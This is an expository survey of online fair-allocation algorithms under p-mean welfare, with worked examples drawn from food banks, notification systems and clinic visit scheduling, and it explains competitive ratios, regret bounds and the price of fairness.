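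The food bank may be able to estimate the totals from past records, and at p = 0 rough estimates are enough. With 10,000 recipients, underestimating every total by a factor of 100 worsens the guarantee of Banerjee and colleagues by only about half, while overestimating every total by a factor of 2 makes it twice as bad. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) needs no estimates but still requires a limit on how much the totals differ. Barman and colleagues suggest instead giving every recipient the same number of tokens to spend on goods as they arrive. This makes the totals equal but leaves the forecasting to the kitchens, which must decide how many tokens to save for goods they haven't seen.

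The goods must also be divisible. If they are not, the recipients must accept random allocation, as *Greedy-Based Online Fair Allocation with Adversarial Input* (2023) points out. A lottery can replace each division, but the guarantees then apply to expected utilities, so the allocation is judged ex ante, before the lottery is drawn.

### The competitive ratio at each exponent

Barman and colleagues found a rule that produces a single allocation within a factor of order √n log n of the best for every p up to 1 at once. By tuning the rule to the exponent, they reduced this factor to log³ n near p = 0. For negative exponents, their rules were far from the limits they could prove. At p = −1, for example, they achieved a factor of about √n and proved that no rule can do better than about n^(1/3).

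Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) closed most of these gaps in *The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation in Online p-Mean Welfare Maximization*. The table gives the best achievable ratios, omitting constants and smaller factors. Logarithms are natural, and q stands for −p. For 10,000 recipients, 1/log n is about 0.11.

| Exponent p | Best ratio, roughly | With 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| From 1/log n to 1 | 1/p | 1 at p = 1, 2 at p = 0.5, 5 at p = 0.2 |
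| Within 1/log n of 0 | log n | 9 |
| From −1 to −1/log n | n^(q/(q+1)) | 22 at p = −0.5, 100 at p = −1 |
| −1 and below | √n | 100 |

The ratio 1/p comes from an older greedy rule by Devanur and Jain, which doesn't require the totals. For p in a narrow band just below −1/log n, the best ratio is some power of log n, but nobody has determined which.

The ratio climbs steeply as the exponent falls from 0 to −1 and then stops rising. This is almost the reverse of the drug trial, where lowering the exponent from 1 to −1 worsened the guarantee by at most logarithmic factors and the serious losses began below −1. Banerjee and colleagues had called the lowest utility a problematic objective because no rule can achieve a ratio much better than √n for it, but the harmonic mean (exponent −1) is about as hard.

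The last column shows how the ratio grows, but its values are not forecasts for a food bank. The formula gives 6 at p = −0.25, which is lower than the 9 at p = 0, only because it omits factors that matter. With all the factors included, the proofs guarantee a ratio of about 18 at p = 0 and about 1,200 at p = −1, compared with 10,000 for splitting everything equally. The impossibility proof for p = −1 rules out only ratios below about 5 when there are 10,000 recipients.

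### A greedy rule based on Nash welfare

A single rule achieves the ratios in the table from p = −1 up to p = 1/log n. It gives each good to the recipient with the highest priority, which is the recipient's value for the good divided by its utility so far. A recipient with utility 0.2 who values a good at 0.03 has priority 0.15, so it comes before one with utility 0.5 who values the good at 0.06 and has priority 0.12. The food bank applies the rule to one thin slice of a good at a time, and a recipient's priority falls as it receives more slices. A small gain raises the logarithm of a utility by about the gain divided by the utility, so giving each slice to the recipient with the highest priority raises the geometric mean the most.

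The rule fails without a suitable starting point. A recipient with almost nothing has an extremely high priority, even for goods it barely values. Banerjee and colleagues give an example in which each recipient in turn is the main beneficiary of n successive goods, each worth about 1/n to it. The others value these goods very little, but they have so little that their priority is high, and their values grow fast enough to keep it high. Each main beneficiary gets little more than the first of its n goods, so nearly everyone ends up with about 1/n, although almost 1 was possible.

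Banerjee and colleagues fix this by having the food bank split half of every good equally, which guarantees each recipient a final utility of at least 1/(2n). The food bank applies the greedy rule to the other half and counts the guaranteed 1/(2n) as part of each recipient's utility from the start.

Let uᵢ be recipient i's final utility under this combined rule, and let wᵢ be its utility under any other division of the same goods, including the best one with foresight. Then

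(w₁/u₁ + w₂/u₂ + … + wₙ/uₙ) / n ≤ 2 log(n + 1)

Huang and colleagues call this the fundamental lemma of Nashian allocation. They state it without the factor of 2, for a version of the problem in which the equal share does not use up any of the goods.

The proof compares the two divisions slice by slice. Let r be the highest ratio of value to current utility when a slice arrives. The greedy rule hands out half of the slice, so the sum of the logarithms of all utilities rises by r/2 times the size of the slice. Utilities only grow, so each recipient's value for the slice divided by its final utility is at most r. However the other division splits the slice, the sum of the ratios wᵢ/uᵢ therefore grows by at most r times the size of the slice, which is twice the rise in the sum of the logarithms.

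Over all the slices, the ratios sum to at most twice the total rise in the logarithms. Each utility starts at 1/(2n) and ends at no more than 1/2 + 1/(2n), which is n + 1 times its starting value. Each logarithm therefore rises by at most log(n + 1), which proves the lemma.

With 10,000 recipients, the average of the ratios wᵢ/uᵢ is at most 18.4. Their geometric mean cannot exceed their average, so the competitive ratio at p = 0 is also at most 18.4. The lemma also implies that no other division, even with perfect foresight, could make more than about 1,840 of the 10,000 recipients a hundred times better off. It is useful at other exponents too, because it limits how many recipients the rule can neglect badly.

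### Extending the rule to other exponents

The rule needs no change when p is close to 0. Nonzero exponents give recipients unequal weight in the score, but the equal share keeps all utilities within a factor of about n of each other, so their p-th powers differ by a factor of at most about n^|p|. If p is within 1/log n of 0, this factor is at most e (about 2.7), and the guarantee remains of order log n. This range of exponents is −0.11 to 0.11 with 10,000 recipients and narrows to −0.07 to 0.07 with a million.

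For p between −1 and 0, the rule is still nearly the best possible, but the competitive ratio is higher. Suppose a fraction f of the recipients receive only about 1/n each. By the lemma, no other division could have given them more than 1/(fn) on average, up to logarithmic factors. If f is large, these recipients are hard to serve even with foresight, so the planner's score is also low. The rule compares worst with the planner when the neglected group is just small enough for the planner to have served it tolerably. Then f is about n^(−q/(q+1)) and the competitive ratio is about 1/f.

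At p = −1 with 10,000 recipients, this critical group has 100 members. Each gets a utility of 0.0001 under the rule, but with foresight the planner could have given each 0.01. If everyone else has a utility of 1, the harmonic mean is 0.50 with foresight and 0.0099 without it.

Below −1 the same bound would keep rising, to 1,000 at p = −3 and towards 10,000 at the egalitarian extreme, where one recipient at 1/n is enough to ruin the score. Huang and colleagues therefore reserve a further part of each good for the few who are falling behind. Helping those with the lowest utility so far would be a mistake, since some of them may only be waiting for goods that nobody else wants. The food bank instead helps the recipients with the lowest value of

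utility so far + (value still to come) / √(n log(n + 1))

With 10,000 recipients, the divisor is about 303. A kitchen with utility 0.001 and value of 0.9 still to come has a figure of 0.0040. A second kitchen, with utility 0.002 but value of only 0.1 still to come, gets help first because its figure is lower, at 0.0023, even though it has received more. The rule of Barman and colleagues had a similar provision for "vulnerable" recipients with little value still to come.

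The divisor matches the number of recipients who can be below the critical level at any time, which the lemma implies is at most about 303. If the food bank splits the reserved part equally among them, each gets at least 1/303 of its value for that part. This makes up for the fall in the second term as the good passes, so no recipient's figure drops below the critical level. When all the goods have arrived, the second term is zero and the figure is the recipient's utility. The resulting competitive ratio is of order √(n log n) for every p of −1 or less.

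### Sequences that defeat every rule

Even if the food bank knows every total, it doesn't know which recipients will have to compete with each other later. Banerjee and colleagues use this to build a hard example for the lowest utility. In it, 10,000 recipients are split into 100 groups of 100. For each group, there is first one good worth 0.5 to every member, then a separate good for each member except one, worth 0.5 to that member. At the end, the 100 exceptions have to share a single good worth 0.5 to each of them.

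When a group's shared good arrives, the group's members look identical, so the food bank cannot do better than splitting it equally. The exceptions end up with 0.01 each and everyone else with 0.505. A planner who knew the future would have given most of each shared good to that group's exception, leaving everyone with about 0.5.

| p | Without foresight | With foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
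| 0 | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.338 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.098 | 0.500 |
| −5 | 0.025 | 0.500 |
| −∞ | 0.010 | 0.500 |

The ratio is 50 at the egalitarian extreme but 1.5 at p = −1, so proving that p = −1 is also hard requires a different example. The one in the full version of Huang and colleagues' paper begins with a good that accounts for most of every recipient's total value. The recipients who get the most of it then leave, each with a small good that brings its total value to 1. Those who got the least stay and compete for the next good, which accounts for most of their remaining value, and the process repeats. Each recipient in the last group gets about 1/n in each round, while a planner who knew the future would have saved all the contested goods for that group. One round gives a ratio of order n^(1/3) at p = −1, the same rate as the older bound of Barman and colleagues, and more rounds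 bring it close to √n.

Near p = 0, a few neglected recipients hardly affect the score, so a hard example must leave nearly everyone badly off. The opponent arranges the recipients in small groups of M and sends each group one good. The member who gets the smallest share, at most 1/M, drops out until the end, when the dropouts compete for a few goods, too few to help most of them much. The others form new groups, and the next goods are worth e times as much. Because the totals are fixed at 1, values can grow only from about 1/√n to 1, which allows about ½ log n rounds. Each round removes a fraction 1/M of the remaining recipients, so M must be somewhat smaller than log n for nearly everyone to drop out. The loss is of order log n / log log n.

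Most of these examples rely on an opponent who watches each division and turns against whoever got least, and donors do not behave like that. In the example with 100 groups, the exceptions can be picked at random, but the goods still have to arrive in a pattern that real donations are unlikely to follow. In *Prophet Inequalities Beyond Utilitarian Social Welfare*, Halpern, Manohara and Psomas (2026) studied a related problem in which people arrive one by one with values drawn independently from a known distribution. They found a rule that keeps at least 70 percent of the planner's welfare, measured on expected utilities, at every p up to 1. This suggests that the large ratios here come more from the worst-case sequences than from the exponent.

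### One rule, but different ideals

A food bank can get a nearly optimal guarantee for every p up to 1/log n without choosing a particular p. It can split each good in half and run the greedy rule with an equal share on one half and the version with extra help on the other. Every recipient then gets at least half of what either rule alone would have given it, so each guarantee worsens by at most a factor of 2. Huang and colleagues see the greedy rule's wide applicability as further evidence that Nash welfare balances efficiency and fairness well.

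The result does not fully support that conclusion. The rule is nearly optimal only among rules that lack foresight, and at p = −1 it may achieve only a hundredth of the best possible score. The competitive ratio also measures how close the rule's score is to the best one, not how similar its allocation is to the best allocation.

Suppose a food bank has 100 deliveries to divide among 10,000 kitchens. Of these, 9,900 are general kitchens that can use any delivery and value each one at 0.01. The other 100 are specialist kitchens. Each specialist can use only one particular delivery, different from every other specialist's, and values it at 1. Each kitchen's values add up to 1. With perfect foresight, the best allocations are as follows.

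| p | Utility of each specialist kitchen | Utility of each general kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| −1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| −∞ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

As p moves from 0 to the egalitarian extreme, a specialist kitchen's utility in the ideal allocation falls by a factor of 100, while a general kitchen's hardly changes. The greedy rule with its equal share gives the general kitchens almost 0.0001 each and the specialists between 0.005 and 0.01, depending on when their delivery arrives. It scores within about 1 percent of the best at p = 0, at p = −1 and at the egalitarian extreme. But it gives the specialists 5 to 10 times what the ideal allocation for p = −1 gives them, and 50 to 100 times what the egalitarian one does.

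## Dividing goods when past records help

Yang and colleagues assume that what arrives at the food bank is random rather than chosen by an opponent. The food bank can then do nearly as well as a planner with perfect foresight, for every finite exponent below 1.

In this model, T items arrive one at a time, and each of n recipients values an item at between 0 and some maximum. A recipient's utility is the total value it has received divided by T. Regret compares the food bank with the planner who has foresight and may split items, whereas the food bank's basic rule gives each item whole to one recipient. The worst-case guarantees required knowing the recipients' total values in advance, but this model does not.

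### A greedy rule for every exponent

The rule gives each item to whichever recipient makes the p-mean of the utilities so far highest, ignoring everything still to come. If the item is small compared with what the recipients already hold, this means comparing

value × (utility so far)^(p−1)

The second factor is the marginal weight from the proof of the transfer principle. At p = 0, the product is value divided by utility, which is also the priority in the Nash-based rule for worst-case arrivals. That rule uses the same priority for a wide range of values of p, but here the priority changes with p.

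Suppose two soup kitchens hold goods worth 10 and 2, and value the next item at 6 and 3. The first kitchen values the item twice as much but already has five times as much. The formula gives them equal priority when 5^(1−p) = 2, or p ≈ 0.57. The first kitchen gets the item if p is higher, and the second gets it if p is lower.

These items are not small, though. The full rule compares (16, 2) with (10, 5) and switches at about 0.49. The formula overstates the second kitchen's claim because that kitchen holds only 2, so its need falls considerably as it receives an item worth 3. If the kitchens held 1,000 and 200 instead, the full rule would switch at about 0.57, matching the formula. The approximation can therefore mislead early on, but it improves as the totals grow.

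### How the rule corrects its own imbalances

Although this rule does not take future items into account, it cannot let a kitchen fall further and further behind, provided that the kitchen values some of what arrives. For example, if an item goes to kitchen A although kitchen B values it half as much as A does, then B's utility so far must have been at least a certain share of A's, minus B's value for that item.

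| p | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of A's utility | 0.1% | 25% | 50% | 71% | 84% |

If B has less than this share, A cannot win the item. In general, the share is (B's value / A's value)^(1/(1−p)), so a lower p keeps the kitchens' totals closer together.

Yang and colleagues use this to show that after a short initial period, of order n + log(nT) items, every recipient's average utility stays above a fixed positive level until the end, with probability at least 1 − 1/T. They need this floor because the marginal weights grow without limit as a utility approaches zero, and one careless decision could then cause a large loss. Giving everyone a few items at the start would not be enough, because a recipient's total utility has to keep growing in proportion to the number of items to stop the average from sinking back towards zero.

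### Why regret falls at about 1/T

Suppose every item is an independent draw from one distribution, which the food bank does not know. The expected regret of the greedy rule is then at most

C × n log T / T

where C depends on p, on the distribution and on the maximum value. Learning from T random observations usually leaves an error of order 1/√T, so a loss of only about 1/T may seem surprising.

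Small imbalances reduce welfare very little. If two identical kitchens should each end up with 5 but get 5.1 and 4.9, each is off by 0.1, but the geometric mean falls by only about 0.001. Chance typically pushes average utilities off target by an amount of order 1/√T, and the welfare loss depends on the square of that error, so it is of order 1/T.

The proof for the greedy rule arrives at the rate by a different route. Take any set of weights on the recipients. From these one can calculate an upper bound on the logarithm of the best possible welfare, as an average of one term per item. The term contains the highest weighted value anyone puts on the item, plus an amount that depends only on the weights. Yang and colleagues track the quantity

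t × log(p-mean of average utilities after t items)

and show that each greedy decision raises it by at least that item's term under the current weights, minus an error of order 1/t. The error is so small because item t can move the averages by only about 1/t, so the weights hardly change while the food bank hands it over.

Because the current weights depend only on past items and the next item is a fresh draw, its term is on average at least as large as under the best fixed weights. Those fixed weights already give an upper bound on what foresight could achieve. The remaining loss is the sum of the errors, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which is about log T. Dividing by T gives a rate of about (log T)/T. The argument fails if the distribution changes, because weights that suited Monday's deliveries may be wrong for Friday's.

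An earlier algorithm, from Balseiro and Xia's *Uniformly Bounded Regret in Dynamic Fair Allocation* (2022), has a slightly better rate but needs far more information. It assumes that the food bank knows the exact distribution, that there are finitely many types of item, and that items are divisible. Its total regret over all T items stays below a constant, so its average regret is of order 1/T at any finite exponent. The greedy rule needs none of these assumptions, but its rate is worse by a factor of log T, which is about 9 for 10,000 items.

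Neither result extends to the egalitarian limit, where welfare is the lowest utility. In the example with 5.1 and 4.9, the loss is 0.002 at p = −1 and about 0.02 at p = −20, but 0.1 in the egalitarian limit. There, the loss from a small imbalance is proportional to the imbalance instead of its square. Balseiro and Xia found that their simple policy's total regret can grow like √T in this case, and they designed a separate policy for it. Yang and colleagues do not cover the egalitarian case.

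Their constant C also rises steeply as p falls. Even for the most favourable distribution, one factor in the proof is at least 8,192 at p = −1 and about 42 million at p = −2. C grows as p approaches 1 too, but that must be a weakness of the proof, since the greedy rule makes no mistakes at p = 1. Regret may not grow in proportion to the number of recipients, n, even though n is a factor in the bound. The distribution describes how all n recipients value the items, so adding recipients may also change C.

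### One record of a changing week

Donations vary with the day and the season. If the distribution can change arbitrarily and the food bank has no other data, no algorithm can make regret vanish, however many items arrive.

A simple case shows why. In the first half of the week, every delivery is worth 1 to both kitchens. In the second half, each is worth 1 to one kitchen and nothing to the other, but the food bank doesn't know which. Its safest choice is to split the first half equally. If only A values the later deliveries, the kitchens end up with average utilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A planner who knew this in advance would have given the whole first half to B, leaving each kitchen with 0.5. Regret is 0.033 at p = 0.5, 0.067 at p = 0 and 0.125 at p = −1, regardless of the number of deliveries.

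If deliveries follow the same pattern each week, a food bank could use last week's record to decide how to divide this week's goods. Yang and colleagues assume that the food bank has a record of one earlier sequence of T items, with each item drawn independently from the same distribution as the item in the same position this time. This provides only one sample from each distribution. Estimating all T distributions accurately enough for the 1/T rate would take on the order of T such records, or about a thousand past weeks for a food bank with a thousand deliveries a week.

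Their algorithm doesn't estimate anything. When an item arrives, the food bank

1. takes the utilities so far as given,
2. pretends that the rest of the week will repeat the record exactly,
3. works out the division of the current item and the imagined later ones that gives the highest p-mean, and
4. carries out that plan for the current item only.

It then makes a new plan when the next item arrives. In this version, the food bank may have to split items, because finding the best division of whole items is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A second version calculates only one weight per recipient and gives the whole item to the recipient with the highest weighted value.

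That weight has the same form as in the greedy rule, but it uses the utility a recipient is expected to end up with instead of its utility so far. The kitchens in the example hold 1,000 and 200 and value an item at 6 and 3. If the record contains many later deliveries that suit the second kitchen, so that the plan leaves both with 2,000, their weights are equal. The first kitchen then gets the item for every p, whereas the greedy rule would give it to the second for any p below 0.57.

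One record is enough because the food bank makes costly mistakes only rarely. Imagine a second planner who must accept every decision made so far but can see the real items still to come. That planner's achievable welfare starts at the hindsight optimum and ends at the food bank's actual result. It falls only when the two planners would treat an item differently. With enough items, the record and the real future lead to nearly the same final utilities, with a gap of order √(n log T / T). The planners can therefore disagree only about items for which two recipients are nearly tied. Such items are rare, and giving one to the wrong recipient costs little. Multiplying the small chance of a mistake by its small cost gives a regret of at most

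C × ρ n log T / T

with a different constant C. The number ρ limits how tightly values may cluster, since clustering could make near-ties common. The probability density of the values can be at most ρ times what it would be if they were spread evenly over the whole range. This rules out goods that are always worth exactly 0 or 1, so the bound does not cover the two-kitchen example, although re-planning from an accurate record solves it.

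ρ can be very large when there are many recipients. If the values of n recipients are independent and spread evenly over only the upper half of the range, ρ is 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for ten recipients and about a million for twenty.

The other assumption is that the best division with foresight always gives every recipient an average utility above some fixed level. The constant depends on n only through this level. Each item goes to one recipient or is shared, so the average utilities cannot add up to more than the maximum value of one item. With n recipients, the level is at most 1/n of that maximum, so the constant must get worse as n grows. The constant also contains the square of the largest possible ratio between two recipients' marginal weights. If utilities can differ by a factor of ten, that ratio, before squaring, is 10 at p = 0, 100 at p = −1 and 10,000 at p = −3.

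### When the record misleads

Last week may not resemble this one. Yang and colleagues measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change in values that would turn one distribution into the other, with the changes added up over all recipients. If each of two kitchens values every delivery at 0.05 more than it did last week, the distance is 0.1. They calculate it for each place in the sequence and average the results to get W. The regret of re-planning is then at most

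C₁ √(log T / (nT)) + C₂ W

once T is large enough compared with n log T. The first term comes from the randomness of the record and shrinks as the number of items grows. The second does not, so a record that is consistently wrong can cause a permanent loss, but a slightly wrong one causes only a slight loss. The food bank doesn't have to know W or change the algorithm.

Even when W is 0, this bound falls only at a rate of about 1/√T. It holds without the limit on clustering, so it also covers goods worth exactly 0 or 1.

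A bad record can be worse than none. Suppose last week's late deliveries suited only B, but this week's suit only A. Re-planning gives A the whole first half and saves the second half for B, who cannot use it. The average utility is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the regret at p = 0 is 0.5, compared with 0.067 for an equal split of the early deliveries. The bound allows for this because W is 1, since each late delivery differs from the record by 1 for both kitchens and late deliveries make up half the week. Re-planning is robust to small errors, but the algorithm does not detect when the record has stopped being useful.

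### Tests on notifications and films

The main experiments used two sets of real preferences. The first comes from Instagram, where the items are 41,072 opportunities to send a user a notification and the recipients are four notification types (likes, comments, new posts and a daily digest of stories). *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees* (2024) explains that a different engineering team owns each type and tries to improve its own metrics. The p-mean here protects the worst-served team, not the worst-served user. According to *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing in Fisher Markets and Paced Auctions* (2024), the original data cover about 60,000 users over ten days in September 2022.

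The second dataset is MovieLens, a collection of 100,836 film ratings by 610 users. The recipients are the ten most frequent genres, and a genre's utility is the expected number of its recommendations that users accept. Yang and colleagues used the ratings to estimate the chance that a user accepts a recommendation.

The experiments used three patterns of arrival. In the first, every user was drawn at random from the same data. In the second, the period was divided into four or five parts, and in each part a different group of recipients valued everything twice as highly. The third used the real order of events. The experiments also ran the worst-case rules of Barman and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues for comparison.

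At p = 0 with random draws, the greedy rule reached about 99.9 percent of the best possible welfare after 10,000 items on both data sets. The worst-case rules reached no more than 90 percent. This gap is expected, since they set aside part of every good to guard against an adversary, and random draws involve none. The greedy rule also did well with the real order of events, which its guarantee does not cover.

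Re-planning gave the best results in every test. When values changed from one part of the period to the next, it could look poor at first, because it was compared at each point with the best division of the items so far, while it was also allowing for later items. It caught up quickly in the final part. The overall pattern was the same at p = −1 and p = 0.5, so the advantage does not depend on choosing the geometric mean (p = 0).

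The test with the real order of events is weaker evidence about re-planning than it seems. There was no earlier record, so Yang and colleagues made one by adding random errors to the same values the algorithm would then be tested on. A real record from the previous week could be wrong in more systematic ways, for example if a holiday changed what people wanted.

The tests also had only four or ten recipients. With 10,000 soup kitchens, n log T / T does not fall below 1 until about 117,000 items have arrived, even if the constant is 1. But the method is practical for a small number of recipients. Re-planning took less than 30 milliseconds per item on an ordinary desktop processor. At p = 0, re-planning only once every ten items still achieved 99.9 percent of the best possible welfare in all the tests.

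## Weekly visits for a fixed group: who gets them at each exponent

Each week, a clinic allocates k health-worker visits among the same n patients. It can learn how much each patient benefits from a visit only by visiting them. The problem combines the unknown benefits of the drug trial with the fixed group of recipients at the food bank. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, study a general form that also covers ranger patrols in parks and tutoring in schools.

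Each patient can have at most one visit a week. A visit to patient i brings a benefit that varies from week to week around an unknown positive average μᵢ. A patient without a visit gets 0. The clinic chooses each patient's probability of a visit, xᵢ, and these probabilities must add up to k. Patient i's expected benefit that week is μᵢxᵢ, and welfare is the p-mean of the n expected benefits.

Pardeshi and colleagues use expected benefits because there are fewer visits than patients, so at least one patient gets nothing each week. The p-mean of the actual benefits would therefore be 0 for any p of 0 or less. Tu and colleagues showed that judging welfare ex ante makes the exponent irrelevant when participants are interchangeable. The exponent still matters for these patients because some gain more from a visit than others.

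If the clinic keeps the same probabilities every week, a patient's expected weekly benefit is also their long-run average, but this stops being true when the probabilities change. Weekly scores penalize taking turns, as in the earlier example with two people and two weeks. If two patients alternate, the score at p = 0 is 0 every week, although each patient gets as many visits in the long run as if a coin toss decided each week.

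### The best visit probabilities

Suppose for now that the clinic knows the average benefits. For p below 1 and not equal to 0, maximizing the p-mean is the same as maximizing the sum of (μᵢxᵢ)ᵖ/p. A small increase in patient i's visit probability raises this sum at the rate

μᵢ × (μᵢxᵢ)^(p−1) = μᵢᵖ × xᵢ^(p−1)

At the best probabilities this rate is the same for everyone. Otherwise the clinic could raise welfare by moving some probability from a patient with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Setting the rates equal and solving for xᵢ gives

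xᵢ proportional to μᵢ^(p/(1−p))

with the probabilities scaled to add up to k. Using logarithms for p = 0 leads to the same formula. For one visit a week and two patients with benefits of 4 and 1, the results are as follows.

| p | Visit probabilities | Expected benefits | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 3.2 and 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 | 2.5 |
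| −1 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.33 and 0.67 | 2 |
| −∞ | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.6 |

A visit to the first patient does four times as much good. But with equal visits the first patient is also four times as well off, so each unit of benefit to them counts for less. The first effect is stronger when p is above 0, and the second when p is below 0. At p = 0 they cancel, because the geometric mean of the products μᵢxᵢ is the geometric mean of the benefits multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities. The clinic can't change the benefits, so it maximizes the second factor by giving everyone the same chance of a visit.

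The formula can give a patient a probability above 1. The clinic then visits that patient every week and applies the formula again to the remaining visits and patients. With two visits a week, benefits of 9, 1 and 1, and p = 0.5, the formula gives the first patient 1.64 visits. That patient therefore gets one certain visit, and the other two each have a 0.5 chance of getting the second. When p is negative, the patients who gain least reach the limit first.

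### Giving most visits to those who gain least

For any negative p, a patient who gains less from a visit gets more visits. This looks perverse, and it becomes extreme when a patient hardly benefits at all. If the second patient's benefit is 0.01 instead of 1, that patient gets 95 percent of the visits at p = −1, and total benefit falls from 4 to 0.2. In the egalitarian limit, the patient gets 99.75 percent of the visits, and total benefit falls to 0.02. The patient gets nearly all the visits because they help so little, which is the reverse of Nozick's utility monster, who takes everything because it gains so much.

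An egalitarian can reply that, in this model, the patient who gains least from each visit is the worst off. Equal visits would leave the second patient in the table with a quarter of the first patient's benefit, presumably through no fault of their own. Giving the second patient extra visits narrows this gap, but under the formula expected benefits are proportional to μᵢ^(1/(1−p)), so the patient who gains more per visit stays ahead at every finite exponent. At p = −1, the first patient gets half as many visits as the second and still has twice the benefit.

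Kidney transplants raise the same issue. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) point out in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* that maximizing the total healthy life-years gained can disadvantage groups of patients who would gain fewer. Someone who thinks those patients have an equal claim to a kidney has a reason to lower the exponent, but only to p = 0, which gives every patient an equal chance. A negative exponent gives those patients a better chance than the patients who would gain more.

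The egalitarian reply also depends on treating the benefit of the visits as a patient's whole utility. A patient may gain little because they are already healthy. Suppose visits raise the first patient's health from 1 to 5 and the second patient's from 8 to 9, so their gains are still 4 and 1. If the clinic takes the p-mean of their expected health instead of their gains, the first patient gets every visit at every p up to 1, including the egalitarian limit.

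Now suppose the first patient's health is 5 without a visit and 9 with one, while the second patient's is 1 without and 2 with. The first patient gets every visit at p = 0.5, 37.5 percent of them at p = 0, and none at p = −1. Here a negative exponent does favour the patient who is worse off, but a visit would have done the first patient four times as much good. As with any wasteful transfer, the question is whether the gain to the worse-off person justifies the larger loss to the other.

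The objection is therefore strongest against a clinic that applies a negative exponent to gains without considering how healthy its patients already are. Pardeshi and colleagues sketch an extension in which patients have some utility even without a visit. The clinic then has to learn two averages for each patient, and it skips anyone for whom visits probably do harm, even if this leaves some visits unused.

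### The price of fairness

In the two-patient example, moving from p = 1 to p = 0 reduces the total benefit by 37.5 percent. In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis call this percentage loss the price of fairness and prove limits on it for the geometric mean and an egalitarian standard. They extend the limits to every p below 1 in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012).

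The basic result assumes that everyone has the same highest achievable utility and that the possible lists of utilities form a convex set, so any mixture of two possible lists is also possible. Lotteries ensure convexity when utilities are measured in expectation. The loss is then at most the following.

| Number of people | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | p = −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
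| 4 | 18% | 25% | 30% | 36% |
| 100 | 64% | 81% | 90% | 96% |

For n people, the share of the total that is guaranteed to remain is of order n^(−(1−p)/(2−p)). This is 1/√n at p = 0 and 1/n in the egalitarian limit (p → −∞).

One of the simple worst-case examples in the 2011 paper concerns a communication network, but the same arithmetic applies to ten nurses and 100 patients. Ten of the patients each need a different nurse for the whole day, and the other 90 each need all ten nurses at once. A full day of the right care is worth 1 to each patient. The highest total is 10, from serving only the first ten patients. Maximizing the geometric mean gives each of those ten a tenth of a day and each of the other 90 a hundredth, for a total of 1.9, which is 81 percent lower.

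The patients with benefits of 4 and 1 have different maximum utilities, so the table does not apply to them. The 2012 paper gives a weaker bound for this case, which depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest maximum. With two people and a ratio of 4, the bounds on the loss are 15 percent at p = 0.5, 37.5 percent at p = 0, 50 percent at p = −1 and 60.5 percent in the egalitarian limit. The actual losses in the example are the same except for the last, which is 60 percent, so they are about as large as they can be for two people with that ratio.

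Cao and colleagues later found the exact limits on how much total benefit can be lost by maximizing the geometric mean. For two people with equal maximum utilities, the limit is 6.7 percent instead of roughly 9. They also showed that the loss can be largest when one person stands to gain far more than everyone else. If 100 patients share one visit a week and one of them gains vastly more than the rest, maximizing the geometric mean still gives each patient a 1 percent chance of the visit, which loses about 99 percent of the possible total.

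The egalitarian standard in the 2011 paper differs from the limit of the p-mean when people have unequal maximum utilities. It rescales each person's utility so that the maximum is 1, then raises the lowest rescaled utility as far as possible. Under this standard, the patients with benefits of 4 and 1 would each get half the visits. The loss would be 37.5 percent instead of 60 percent, and the objection about patients who gain little would not arise. Both results follow from treating the two patients as equally well off, although one ends up with four times the benefit of the other.

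Real losses can be much smaller than these limits. The 2012 paper tested the idea on air traffic during bad weather, with four airlines and about 4,000 flights a day. An airline's utility was the delay it avoided compared with the existing policy, which prioritizes flights in their originally scheduled order. Maximizing the total cut delays by roughly 10 percent, but some airlines gained nothing. Lowering the exponent p spread the gains more evenly and reduced the total savings by a relatively small amount.

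Bertsimas and colleagues also bound the loss in the other direction, the price of efficiency, which measures how far the lowest utility falls short of its best possible value. When all n people have the same maximum utility, the lowest utility is guaranteed to keep a share of that best value of order n^(−1/(1−p)). Ignoring constants, this share for 100 people is about a hundredth at p = 0 and a tenth at p = −1, so a moderate exponent can leave the worst-off person with very little.

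### Learning the benefits from visits

In practice the clinic has to choose its probabilities while it is still learning the benefits. Pardeshi and colleagues propose an algorithm for this called SWF-UCB (SWF stands for social welfare function), which adapts UCB, the upper-confidence-bound rule from the drug trial. After visiting everyone once, the clinic does the following each week.

1. It calculates an upper limit on each patient's true average benefit, as UCB does for each drug.
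2. It finds the best visit probabilities as if these upper limits were the true benefits.
3. It draws k patients at random with those probabilities, visits them and records how much they benefited.

The clinic can also calculate lower limits. With a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, every patient's true average lies between that patient's lower and upper limits in all weeks simultaneously. The clinic can therefore check its figures at any time without weakening the guarantee.

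These limits on individual benefits also give limits on the best achievable welfare, because welfare never falls when someone's benefit rises. The upper limit is the welfare of the best policy for the upper limits on benefits. Replacing the true benefits with their upper limits cannot lower the score of the policy that is best for the true benefits, and the best policy for the upper limits scores at least as high. The lower limit is the welfare of the best policy for the lower limits on benefits. If the clinic applies this policy to the real patients, welfare is at least as high as calculated, and the best policy for the true benefits does at least as well.

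Suppose the clinic knows only that the first patient's average benefit is between 3 and 5 and the second's is between 0.5 and 1.5. At p = −1, the best achievable welfare is then between 0.50 and 1.25. If the true benefits are 4 and 1, the best achievable welfare is 0.89. A clinic that wants to guarantee welfare of at least 0.8 can keep learning until the lower limit reaches 0.8, then use the policy that achieves that limit.

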